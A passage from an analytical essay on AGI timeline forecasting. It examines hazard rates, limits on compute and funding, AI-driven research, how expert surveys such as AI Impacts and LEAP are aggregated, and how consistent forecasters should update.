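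Patel drew the consequence for later years in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He wrote that AGI comes "this decade or bust", then softened "bust" to a lower probability per year. After 2030, he expected, "the yearly probability of AGI craters". His argument has three premises:

- AI progress has come from growth in training computation, which has more than quadrupled each year.
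- That growth cannot outlast the decade, because of limits on chips, power and the share of the economy that can go into training.
- Better algorithms will not make up the difference, because researchers will have found the easy improvements, at least within deep learning.

Since the yearly probability falls eventually in any forecast, Patel's claim is interesting only if it is about the hazard.

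### What a lower hazard does to the forecast

The next table assumes a hazard of 10% in each year from 2027 to 2030 and three different hazards afterwards.

| Hazard after 2030 | Yearly probability for 2031 | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0% | 34% | 52% | 64% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 34% | 77% | 92% |
| 20% | 13.1% | 34% | 93% | 99% |

The cumulative probability rises every year in all three rows, so its rise is not evidence for or against Patel's view. If the yearly chance drops to 3%, the median date moves only from 2033 to 2039, but the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 90% moves from 2048 to 2092. A claim of near-certainty by the middle of the century therefore depends on the yearly chance staying high long after 2030.

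Patel's own numbers fit this picture better than his slogan does. In the same essay, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work. If we treat that as AGI and assume the hazard falls to 3% after 2030, his estimate implies about a 47% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which makes "bust" slightly more likely. He also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", but the hazard of a log-normal curve declines gradually rather than sharply.

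### How long computing power can keep growing

Computing power is still growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of the last two years, while the world's tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dylan Patel*, the guest expects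 them to hold most of the world's capacity by 2028. Once they do, they can grow only about as fast as the whole industry.

Spending across the whole industry has limits too. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, annual investment would reach about $8 trillion in 2030 and $24 trillion in 2032, more than a fifth of what the world now produces. The cloud companies are also running out of their own money to invest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that in June their capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

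Chip factories expand more slowly than budgets. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July, Rob Wiblin says the number of chip-printing machines grows only 20% a year. The AI industry's chip supply has grown faster than that, partly because production has been diverted from phones, games and ordinary computers. By 2030 the industry is on track to use a huge fraction of all chips and memory, which would leave little more to divert. Chips are already so scarce that the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July.

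Electricity leads to the same conclusion. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record was about 1.1 gigawatts in the spring of 2026. At that pace, the largest site would need more than 50 gigawatts by the end of 2030. All the AI computing in the world now draws tens of gigawatts.

Patel is therefore very probably right that growth must slow around 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first. But the slowdown could be gradual. Suppose spending stops rising and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, as it has in the past. If annual additions had previously been growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's total would still grow 1.84-fold in the first year, 1.64-fold in the second and 1.55-fold in the third, as long as the old chips keep running. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI sees no cause to expect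 a "wall" in 2029.

### The funding limit for a single training system

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about computing trends on LessWrong, made a more precise estimate in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). The largest system that a company could use to train one model cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and he expected that to rise to $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. On the same trend, it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought could not happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. He has put the limit at around $200 billion, reached sometime between 2027 and 2029.

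Once funding stops rising, the computing power of the largest system grows only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. It would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but growing another 2,000-fold would take until 2050. A reader who estimated growth from chip production instead of budgets got 1.56-fold a year, which moves that date up to about 2045.

The difference is large on Shulman's scale. Nesov expected a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028. A run of 10³⁰ operations would follow in about 2030 at the old pace, but not until 2037 at the slower pace.

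Spending in 2026 has not exceeded Nesov's limit. The industry spends several times $200 billion a year, but across many sites, and his limit applies to one system. The largest data centre in an Epoch AI summary, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost about $35 billion. That cost is somewhat more than Nesov predicted for 2026 and less than a fifth of the limit.

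Nesov's trend can be tested in about 2028, when it implies a system about four times as powerful as Meta's Hyperion, the last planned site on Epoch AI's list. Hyperion should have the power of 3.7 million H100s at the start of that year. It would cost roughly $100 billion at New Carlisle's price, adjusted for the usual improvement in chips. The planned sites imply that the power of the largest site will double about every ten months from mid-2026, instead of every seven as it has since 2024. Companies may still announce larger sites, and they can train one model across several, but these plans give some support to a slowdown before 2030.

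A shortage of money now looks less likely to cause the fall. Nesov's limit was based on the assumption that AI would not be a transformative commercial success by 2029, but revenue has since grown very quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for its chips and data centres, much of it before that growth. Google and the chip company Broadcom, which profit from the project, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. The lenders hope to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would require roughly $700 billion of equipment at the first deal's price.

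A $140 billion system is therefore no longer borderline, but a $770 billion system in 2030 remains hard to imagine without a transformed economy. Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the $770 billion system would draw about 15 gigawatts.

Nesov also expected companies to run short of text. An efficient design for his 2028 model would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, the word fragments language models train on. A company might have 100 trillion good ones and have to use each 14 times, which probably wouldn't work very well.

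Even a sudden slowdown in computing power would take time to show in AI's abilities. Another reader of Nesov's post expected progress to become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to make good use of the chips they have. If the hazard in the earlier example stays at 10% until the end of 2032 and then falls to 3%, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 69% instead of 64%. Nesov similarly gives AGI about ten percentage points of probability a year up to a median of 2032 or 2033, and notably less in each later year.

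### When AI does the research

The premise about algorithms rests on the assumption that people will keep doing the research. The main reply to Patel is that AI will do it instead, and that the yearly chance of AGI could then rise just as growth in computing power slows.

Shulman based his version on the history of computer chips. Over a long period, the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Each doubling of effort therefore bought nearly five doublings of computing power. With human researchers this looks like diminishing returns, since the industry needed 18 times the effort to keep improving chips. If AI does the research, however, doubling the computing power doubles the number of researchers. That is far more than the next doubling requires, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Shulman expects this acceleration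 to begin well before AGI, when AI raises researchers' output by 50% or 100%. He grants that a shortage of some other input could slow it again.

In a comment on Patel's essay, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* used this argument to explain why the two disagreed. Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as humans do by 2032, and the forecaster gave the same chance by the end of 2028. The forecaster argued that an invention that seems likely to come in 2032 could arrive later in the year that AI automates the research.

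Nesov's 3.55-fold yearly growth in hardware is 0.55 powers of ten. Shulman's illustrative figure for algorithms, a doubling every eight months, adds another 0.45, for a total of one power of ten a year. When hardware growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, the total falls only 40%, to 0.6, if algorithms keep improving at the same pace. By this rough calculation, AI could make up the difference by speeding up algorithmic progress about 1.9 times, and the AI Futures Project's November estimate of that speedup at Anthropic was already 1.7.

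That factor comes from a company whose computing power is still growing very quickly. AIs doing research, like human researchers, have to test their ideas in experiments, which need chips. If slower growth in chips halved the pace of algorithmic progress, AI would have to multiply that reduced pace by 3.8 to make up the difference.

Wiblin lists this shortage of computing power among four reasons why AGI may still be a long way off. He infers from Anthropic's documents that the company considers computing power a much more important input to its research than staff. He also cites a researcher who said that work that once took a year of a doctorate now takes an afternoon, but that a decade of such improvements has only kept progress roughly constant because the problems get harder. Wiblin thinks that replacing all of a company's staff with AI might only double its rate of progress, or might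 increase it 10 or 20 times.

The direct evidence from 2026 has shifted towards the reply. By the summer Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude was much less impressive at choosing what to work on. AI graders preferred its suggestion 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers believed they had gone the wrong way, but only 20% of the time when the researchers thought they had chosen well. Wiblin noted in July that progress had jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using the model. He attributed the jump to the model's size. METR's November finding that progress had accelerated, mostly because of AI, supersedes that observation, but it does not settle what will happen when the supply of chips tightens.

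A forecaster who cannot tell which effect will win should average the yearly chances they imply. Suppose there is still no AGI at the end of 2030, and the forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI research has taken off, making the yearly chance 20%, or stalled, making it 3%. The overall chance for 2031 is 11.5%, slightly higher than before. If AGI still does not come, the forecaster has to treat the stalled case as more likely, and by 2040 the yearly chance is below 6%. Judged from today, the probability of AGI is 72% by 2040 and 82% by 2050. Allowing for AI-driven research therefore delays the peak for an unsure forecaster but does not remove it.

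### Whether computing power is what is missing

Shulman's argument works only if the growing inputs are the ones AGI needs. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts the argument's logic but doubts that these inputs are the right ones. He thinks, though not very strongly, that AGI requires significant new ideas about intelligence, on the level of probability or gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Such ideas come mainly from a few exceptional thinkers, and one idea often has to come before the next. The number of these thinkers has grown far less than the number of chips. Many newcomers to the field extend the same existing methods, and adding people does little to speed up discoveries that have to happen in sequence.

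Benson-Tilsen also questions the upper end of Shulman's range. Shulman reasons that researchers with enough computing power could get AGI by imitating evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but expects a first attempt to produce nothing interesting. He thinks making it work would also take new ideas, and that the shortcuts that save computation might remove whatever made evolution succeed.

Before the recent advances, he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the following 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% over the 45 years after that. The midpoints of those ranges imply a hazard of about 0.5% a year at first and 1.3% later. On his view, then, the hazard would be higher after the boom in computing power than during it.

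Shulman partly answers the problem that some discoveries must come in sequence. An AI that could do a researcher's work might run at 10 or 100 times human speed, and so fit a century of successive insights into a few years. But this assumes the AI is already capable of such insights, which is the point in dispute.

Events since then partly support each side. When AI agents became useful at the end of 2025, Wiblin could find no progress on the supposed missing ingredients, such as continual learning (the ability to keep improving with experience). More data and computing power had been enough. But the agents were good at well-specified tasks, and Benson-Tilsen had expected language models to do best on short tasks with clear scores and plenty of examples. They still do badly at work without those features. For example, an AI that the company Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café ran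 the café's bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. AI's mathematical proofs are harder to reconcile with the view that only great human thinkers have important ideas, although a proof can be checked at once and a new theory of learning usually can't.

Patel's essay partly supports Benson-Tilsen's view. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. He hoped models could be made to learn continually, but he saw no obvious way to do it. By December, he was moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish in the long term" (Patel, 2025, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*), which is hard to reconcile with "this decade or bust". If AGI requires a new idea, the hazard depends on how many people and AIs are looking for it and how well they can test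 their guesses. Slower growth in computing power would hamper the tests, but the number of researchers does not have to fall in 2030.

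## How expert surveys turn answers into a curve

Well-informed people disagree about whether AGI still needs a new idea, and no measurement has settled the question. A forecaster can leave that judgment to them by asking many of them for their probabilities of AGI and combining the answers.

The best-known effort is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 of them answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the result usually quoted, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Each respondent gave three numbers, and AI Impacts used these to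 build the curve behind that date.

### From three numbers to a curve

AI Impacts put the HLMI question to 1,714 of the respondents. It told them to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, and to consider whether machines could do every task, regardless of whether anyone would use them for it. About half of the group then had to say how many years it would take until the probability of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half had to give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

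| Probability given, years asked for | Median answer | Years given, probability asked for | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The two versions produced different answers, even though respondents were assigned to them at random and so should have held similar beliefs. People who had to name a year put even odds at 20 years, while people who had to name a probability put them at 40. After AI Impacts pooled the answers within each half, the figures were 17 and 34 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate and give the two equal weight.

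Combining them takes a full curve for each person, because one half of the sample said nothing about 40 years and the other half said nothing about 90%. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. The probability density at time *t* is

f(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) e^(−*t*/θ) / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*),

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. For each respondent, a computer looks for the *k* and θ that bring the cumulative curve closest to the three answers, by minimising the sum of the squared differences in probability.

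A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits the answers of a respondent who gave the median dates of 5, 20 and 50 years well. It gives a 10% chance of AGI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 88% within 50. It also gives 99.2% within 100 years and leaves about one chance in 30,000 that AGI still hasn't arrived after 200, although the respondent gave no opinion on either date.

The last step is to average everybody's curves, date by date:

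F(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F_N(*t*)) / N.

For HLMI, the average passes 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. These dates imply a hazard of about 2.9% a year until 2047 and half that afterwards. The hazard falls for the same reason as it did for the forecaster who was torn between two theories. By 2047, most of the remaining probability comes from respondents who always thought HLMI was far off, so the fall doesn't mean that researchers expect AI to slow down in the late 2040s.

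### Where "never" goes

Every gamma curve approaches 100%, and so does an average of them. The method therefore cannot produce a ceiling below 100%, whatever the respondents believe.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI never arrives. Asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, they might answer 10%, 30% and 50%, exactly like the median respondent, and intend the curve to flatten out at 60%. The gamma curve that best fits these answers passes 60% within about a decade of the 40-year mark and reaches roughly 99% after 200 years. If the same researcher had to name the year by which HLMI is 90% likely, they could not answer truthfully, because they think the probability never exceeds 60%.

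Some respondents in that position may have typed an enormous number. The median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was 457,000 years. The mean for a 90% chance of full automation of labour was about a million years. A few people who meant "never", or something close to it, could produce means this large, but so could a few who answered carelessly.

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents could also tick "never" for each probability. The definition was much easier to meet than the one AI Impacts later gave the same term, since the machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2040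 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. About 1% of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for a 10% chance, 4% for a 50% chance and 16.5% for a 90% chance.

So about one researcher in six believed that the probability would never reach 90%, even for this easier milestone and assuming that science continued undisturbed. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, presumably because nobody can average a date with "never". A median can include them, though, because "never" ranks after every date. With one respondent in six answering "never", the median for the whole group falls about 60% of the way through the others' dates, ordered from earliest to latest. The median date for 90% would then have been 2075 or later.

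The AI Impacts curve is therefore not evidence that researchers think AGI is certain to come eventually. It would look the same in the long run even if a third of them privately doubted it.

### How much the calculation matters

Adamczewski reanalyzed the raw 2023 answers using other methods. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. When it can't, squared differences in probability are a poor measure of error, because they count a shift from 90% to 95% as no more serious than one from 50% to 55%. The fitted curve often matches two points exactly and misses the third. One respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98%, cutting the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

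Adamczewski thinks more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He replaced the gamma distribution with a flexible curve that passes through all three points, and was surprised to find that the pooled forecast hardly changed. His curves still rise to 100%, as any ordinary probability distribution does.

The choice of average matters much more. If three experts give an event probabilities of 1%, 10% and 95% by some early date, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. If they give 40%, 97% and 100% by a much later date, the mean is 79% and the median is 97%. The median starts lower and ends higher than the mean, so it makes the group look more confident about when the event will happen. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted.

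| Milestone | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 in the second row is an effect of the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers on full automation form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. As long as more than a fifth of respondents remain near zero, the mean cannot pass 80%, however sure everyone else is. (Adamczewski's rerun also puts the 50% date for full automation at 2110, a little before the published 2116.)

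Adamczewski prefers the median, but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". With the median, pooling the probabilities for a given year produces the same curve as pooling the years for a given probability. Statisticians often recommend a third option, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. It combines 1% and 10% into about 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, whereas the ordinary mean gives about 5% in both cases. Adamczewski couldn't use it because many people had answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer would have decided the result. When he capped the extreme answers, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if nobody could be less than 10% or more than 90% sure, which is odd because AI Impacts had explicitly asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

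No method of averaging shows how much the respondents disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave automation less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The band that AI Impacts prints around its curve shows only the uncertainty in the group's mean, and it is narrow because there were so many respondents. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

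### Why two similar questions differ by 69 years

AI Impacts asked another 774 respondents about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey. That is still 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

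Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as the harder event, since it needs economic deployment as well as capability. This would make the 69 years between the dates the time employers take to adopt the machines, but the survey's wording does not support that. AI Impacts told both groups to think of "feasibility, not adoption". An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly.

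The gap between HLMI and full automation is even wider in the raw answers than in the pooled ones. Among respondents asked for a probability 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

Grace and colleagues cannot explain this, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents might have lowered their figure for full automation to allow for a war or a collapse. This can explain little of the difference, because disruption within 20 years would need a probability of about 93% to bring 30% down to 2% by itself, and few AI researchers can have thought it that likely.

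Respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Some may have ignored the instruction and pictured a world in which machines had already taken the jobs. The order of the questions may instead explain the difference. Before they reached full automation, respondents had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the job hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The largest group of answers, 91 of them, named jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field and one where AI has since advanced fastest.

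In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add a third estimate. They asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extended that rate in a straight line. At that rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and 93 years from the one about full automation.

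The survey contains a smaller contradiction of the same sort. Respondents also estimated when AI could do each of 39 specific tasks, and they gave it a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That is three years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task, including mathematics. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned respondents at random, so the two answers can be treated as the views of one group.

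Adamczewski's solution is to treat HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and pool the answers, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He worries that people will otherwise choose the number that suits them. Of seven recent articles that cited either result, six mentioned only HLMI and none mentioned only full automation. His concern is reasonable, but pooling doesn't make the date a better measurement of anything. If researchers say 30% or 2% depending on the wording, most of them may have no settled opinion for a survey to find. Adamczewski acknowledges this view and calls it rather philosophical, but in practice it means that a difference of a few decades between two surveys may come entirely from how the question was phrased.

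### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Forecasts for mathematics, however, do not appear to have moved earlier. According to Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054, compared with roughly 2050 in the previous year's survey. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

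The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had been closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Some of the difference must come from the word "assist". But panelists who are surveyed every month may also know more about recent progress than researchers who spend 15 minutes on a survey.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

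The Forecasting Research Institute took its AGI results from that panel, LEAP for short. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, and the institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. It asked the AGI questions in a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the assumption that this happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives a rough curve without the "if":

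| Date | If it happens before 2100 | Overall | Average hazard since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% a year |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% a year |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% a year |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% a year |

The overall curve crosses 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises in a straight line between those years. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that is the median only if we assume that AGI will come this century and that the panel will notice. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that both will happen, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047, so their overall probability of AGI by 2047 is around 40%.

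The hazard in the last column is low and surprisingly steady. It shows neither the peak before 2030 that Shulman and Patel describe nor Turchin's steep climb. The experts may reject both arguments, or some may accept one and some the other, and pooling their answers hides the differences.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. A second expert gives 50% and 50%, and a third gives 95% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall probabilities for 2050 are 16%, 25% and about 86%, so their median is 25%. Calculating the size of this error for the real panel would require the individual answers.

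The curve also ends at 2100 and, unlike the gamma curves of AI Impacts, gives no probabilities for later years. The missing 20% covers AGI after that year, AGI that the panel fails to recognise, and no AGI at all, so it is not an estimate of the probability that AGI never arrives.

In the same weeks, the experts also estimated AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their importance. On average, they gave a 35% probability to AI being comparable to electricity, a technology of the century, 24% to it being more like agriculture, and 11% to it being comparable to the rise of the human species. The last two add up to 35%, whereas the overall chance of agreed AGI by 2039 is about 20%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a mean and the other a median, but many of the panel seem to think AI could change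 the world as much as farming did before most of them would call it AGI.

They were more cautious about the near future than that might suggest. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. All three groups expected a horizon of three to four hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured one of just over three hours before the survey closed.

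According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement among them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. This split uses a standard identity, which says that the variance of a pooled forecast equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their central estimates. So even if someone could identify the expert who reasoned best and ignore the others, about half of the variation would remain.

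### Forecasting what people will say

The panel's agreement can come before or after AGI itself. If the panel takes five years to be persuaded, the curve for AGI is five years earlier than the one in the table, and if it agrees too soon, the curve for AGI is later. By the 2090s, the panel would consist almost entirely of new members whom nobody can name today.

The definition also varied within the institute's report. The main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes AGI as the first commercial system to outperform "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote sets a higher human standard, but it omits the cost condition and the vote, and it does not require success in every occupation. An expert who had the footnote in mind would have forecast a different event, and it is hard to say whether that event would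 come earlier or later.

A reader raised a more serious problem with an earlier result and thought it quite likely that the institute had misreported the experts' answers. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to a slow scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

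The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that most of the others will choose something slower, answers 23%. So does an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that the entire panel will choose it. The first expert may well think that rapid progress has almost no chance. A scenario can also be the best match without coming true, because a world that falls between moderate and rapid progress still has to be matched to one of the three scenarios. The 23% is a valid forecast of a future poll, but it can't be read as the probability that AI will be curing cancer by 2030.

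The institute began asking about opinions in a 2022 tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months debating threats to humanity. It asked them when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster thought there was about a 1% chance of this by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Making one philosopher the judge avoids an argument about definitions, and participants who knew Bostrom's writing could at least guess what he would count as AGI. But the forecast also includes the chance that he would be unusually quick or slow to decide.

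The debates in the tournament did little to bring the superforecasters and the AI experts closer together. By the end, the median superforecaster put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at around 3%. A pooled figure would be easier to trust if the two groups had reached it through argument than if it came only from averaging their answers.

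### Who answers, and what they know

Low response rates are a common complaint about the AI Impacts surveys. About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. Katja Grace notes in *FAQ* that this is normal for such a large mailing, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts offered many of the participants $50 and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk would not be especially likely to sign up. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

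Grace found that two groups were less likely to take part. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they are only around a tenth of the field. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A perfectly representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Both effects are much smaller than the 17-year difference between asking people for a date and asking them for a probability.

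The invitation list may matter more. It contains people who publish, which leaves out anyone at a leading AI company whose work stays secret. These people know more than most about the newest systems, but they also have a financial interest in AI's success, so adding them might not improve the forecast.

How stable expert opinion appears also depends on whether the same people answer each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2058 that the paper gives for the 2016 survey. The 2019 survey also included people who had answered in 2016, and their pooled date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

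Grace and colleagues say that knowing a lot about AI does not make someone good at forecasting it, and cite earlier research in which subject experts forecast poorly. They count the framing effects as evidence against their own respondents' forecasting skill. As an extreme example, they cite the 2022 tournament's researchers, who asked college graduates about the size of existential risks from AI in different ways and got answers almost six orders of magnitude apart. Graduates who had first seen the odds of some very unlikely events gave far lower numbers. Grace and colleagues hope that AI researchers are less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers.

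In some fields, the average of many poor guesses is quite accurate because the individual errors cancel out. This works only when the errors differ from person to person. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same systems, and if most of them overlook the same thing, surveying 2,778 of them instead of 278 won't correct the error.

Experts may not realise how much they disagree. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far their own view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". Yet among those asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, about one in seven said seven or fewer, and about as many said 50 or more.

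## How forecasts change from one year to the next

Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Many individual forecasters have moved the same way. However, a forecaster with consistent beliefs cannot treat these revisions as a trend and expect their probability of AGI by a given date, such as 2035, to be higher next year than it is now.

Take a forecaster who knows that the hazard is 20% in every year. The probability of AGI within four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A year later, there is a 20% chance that AGI has arrived and the probability is 100%. There is an 80% chance that it has not, in which case three years are left and the probability drops to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The average is

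0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 48.8% = 59%,

which is where the forecaster started.

The same is true of any other news. If the forecaster is about to learn exactly one of several things, E₁, E₂ and so on, then

P(AGI by 2035) = P(E₁) × P(AGI by 2035, given E₁) + P(E₂) × P(AGI by 2035, given E₂) + …

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow. So a person who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance today but expects to give it 60% next year after learning more should say 60% now.

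The rule applies to the average revision, not the most likely one, so a consistent forecaster may still expect to revise downwards in most years.

The chance of AGI within *the next* four years changes differently from the chance by a fixed date, because its deadline moves back a year every year. With a constant hazard of 20% a year, it stays at 59% for as long as AGI has not arrived. With hazards of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% in successive years, it starts at 70% and rises to 83% after a year without AGI. A forecaster can predict this rise without being inconsistent. Over the same year, the probability for the original deadline falls from 70% to 66%. Some people who say that the chance of AGI grows every year may be thinking of the moving deadline.

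Median dates don't follow the rule either. At a constant hazard of 20% a year, the median is always about three years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. The absence of AGI alone can never make a median earlier. A forecaster whose median moves a year later each year may have learned only that AGI hasn't arrived, but one whose median moves earlier must have seen other evidence, changed their reasoning or changed the question.

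### How much movement is too much

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this logic into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure the movement of a probability by adding up the squares of its changes, and measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster, the two are linked:

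expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty.

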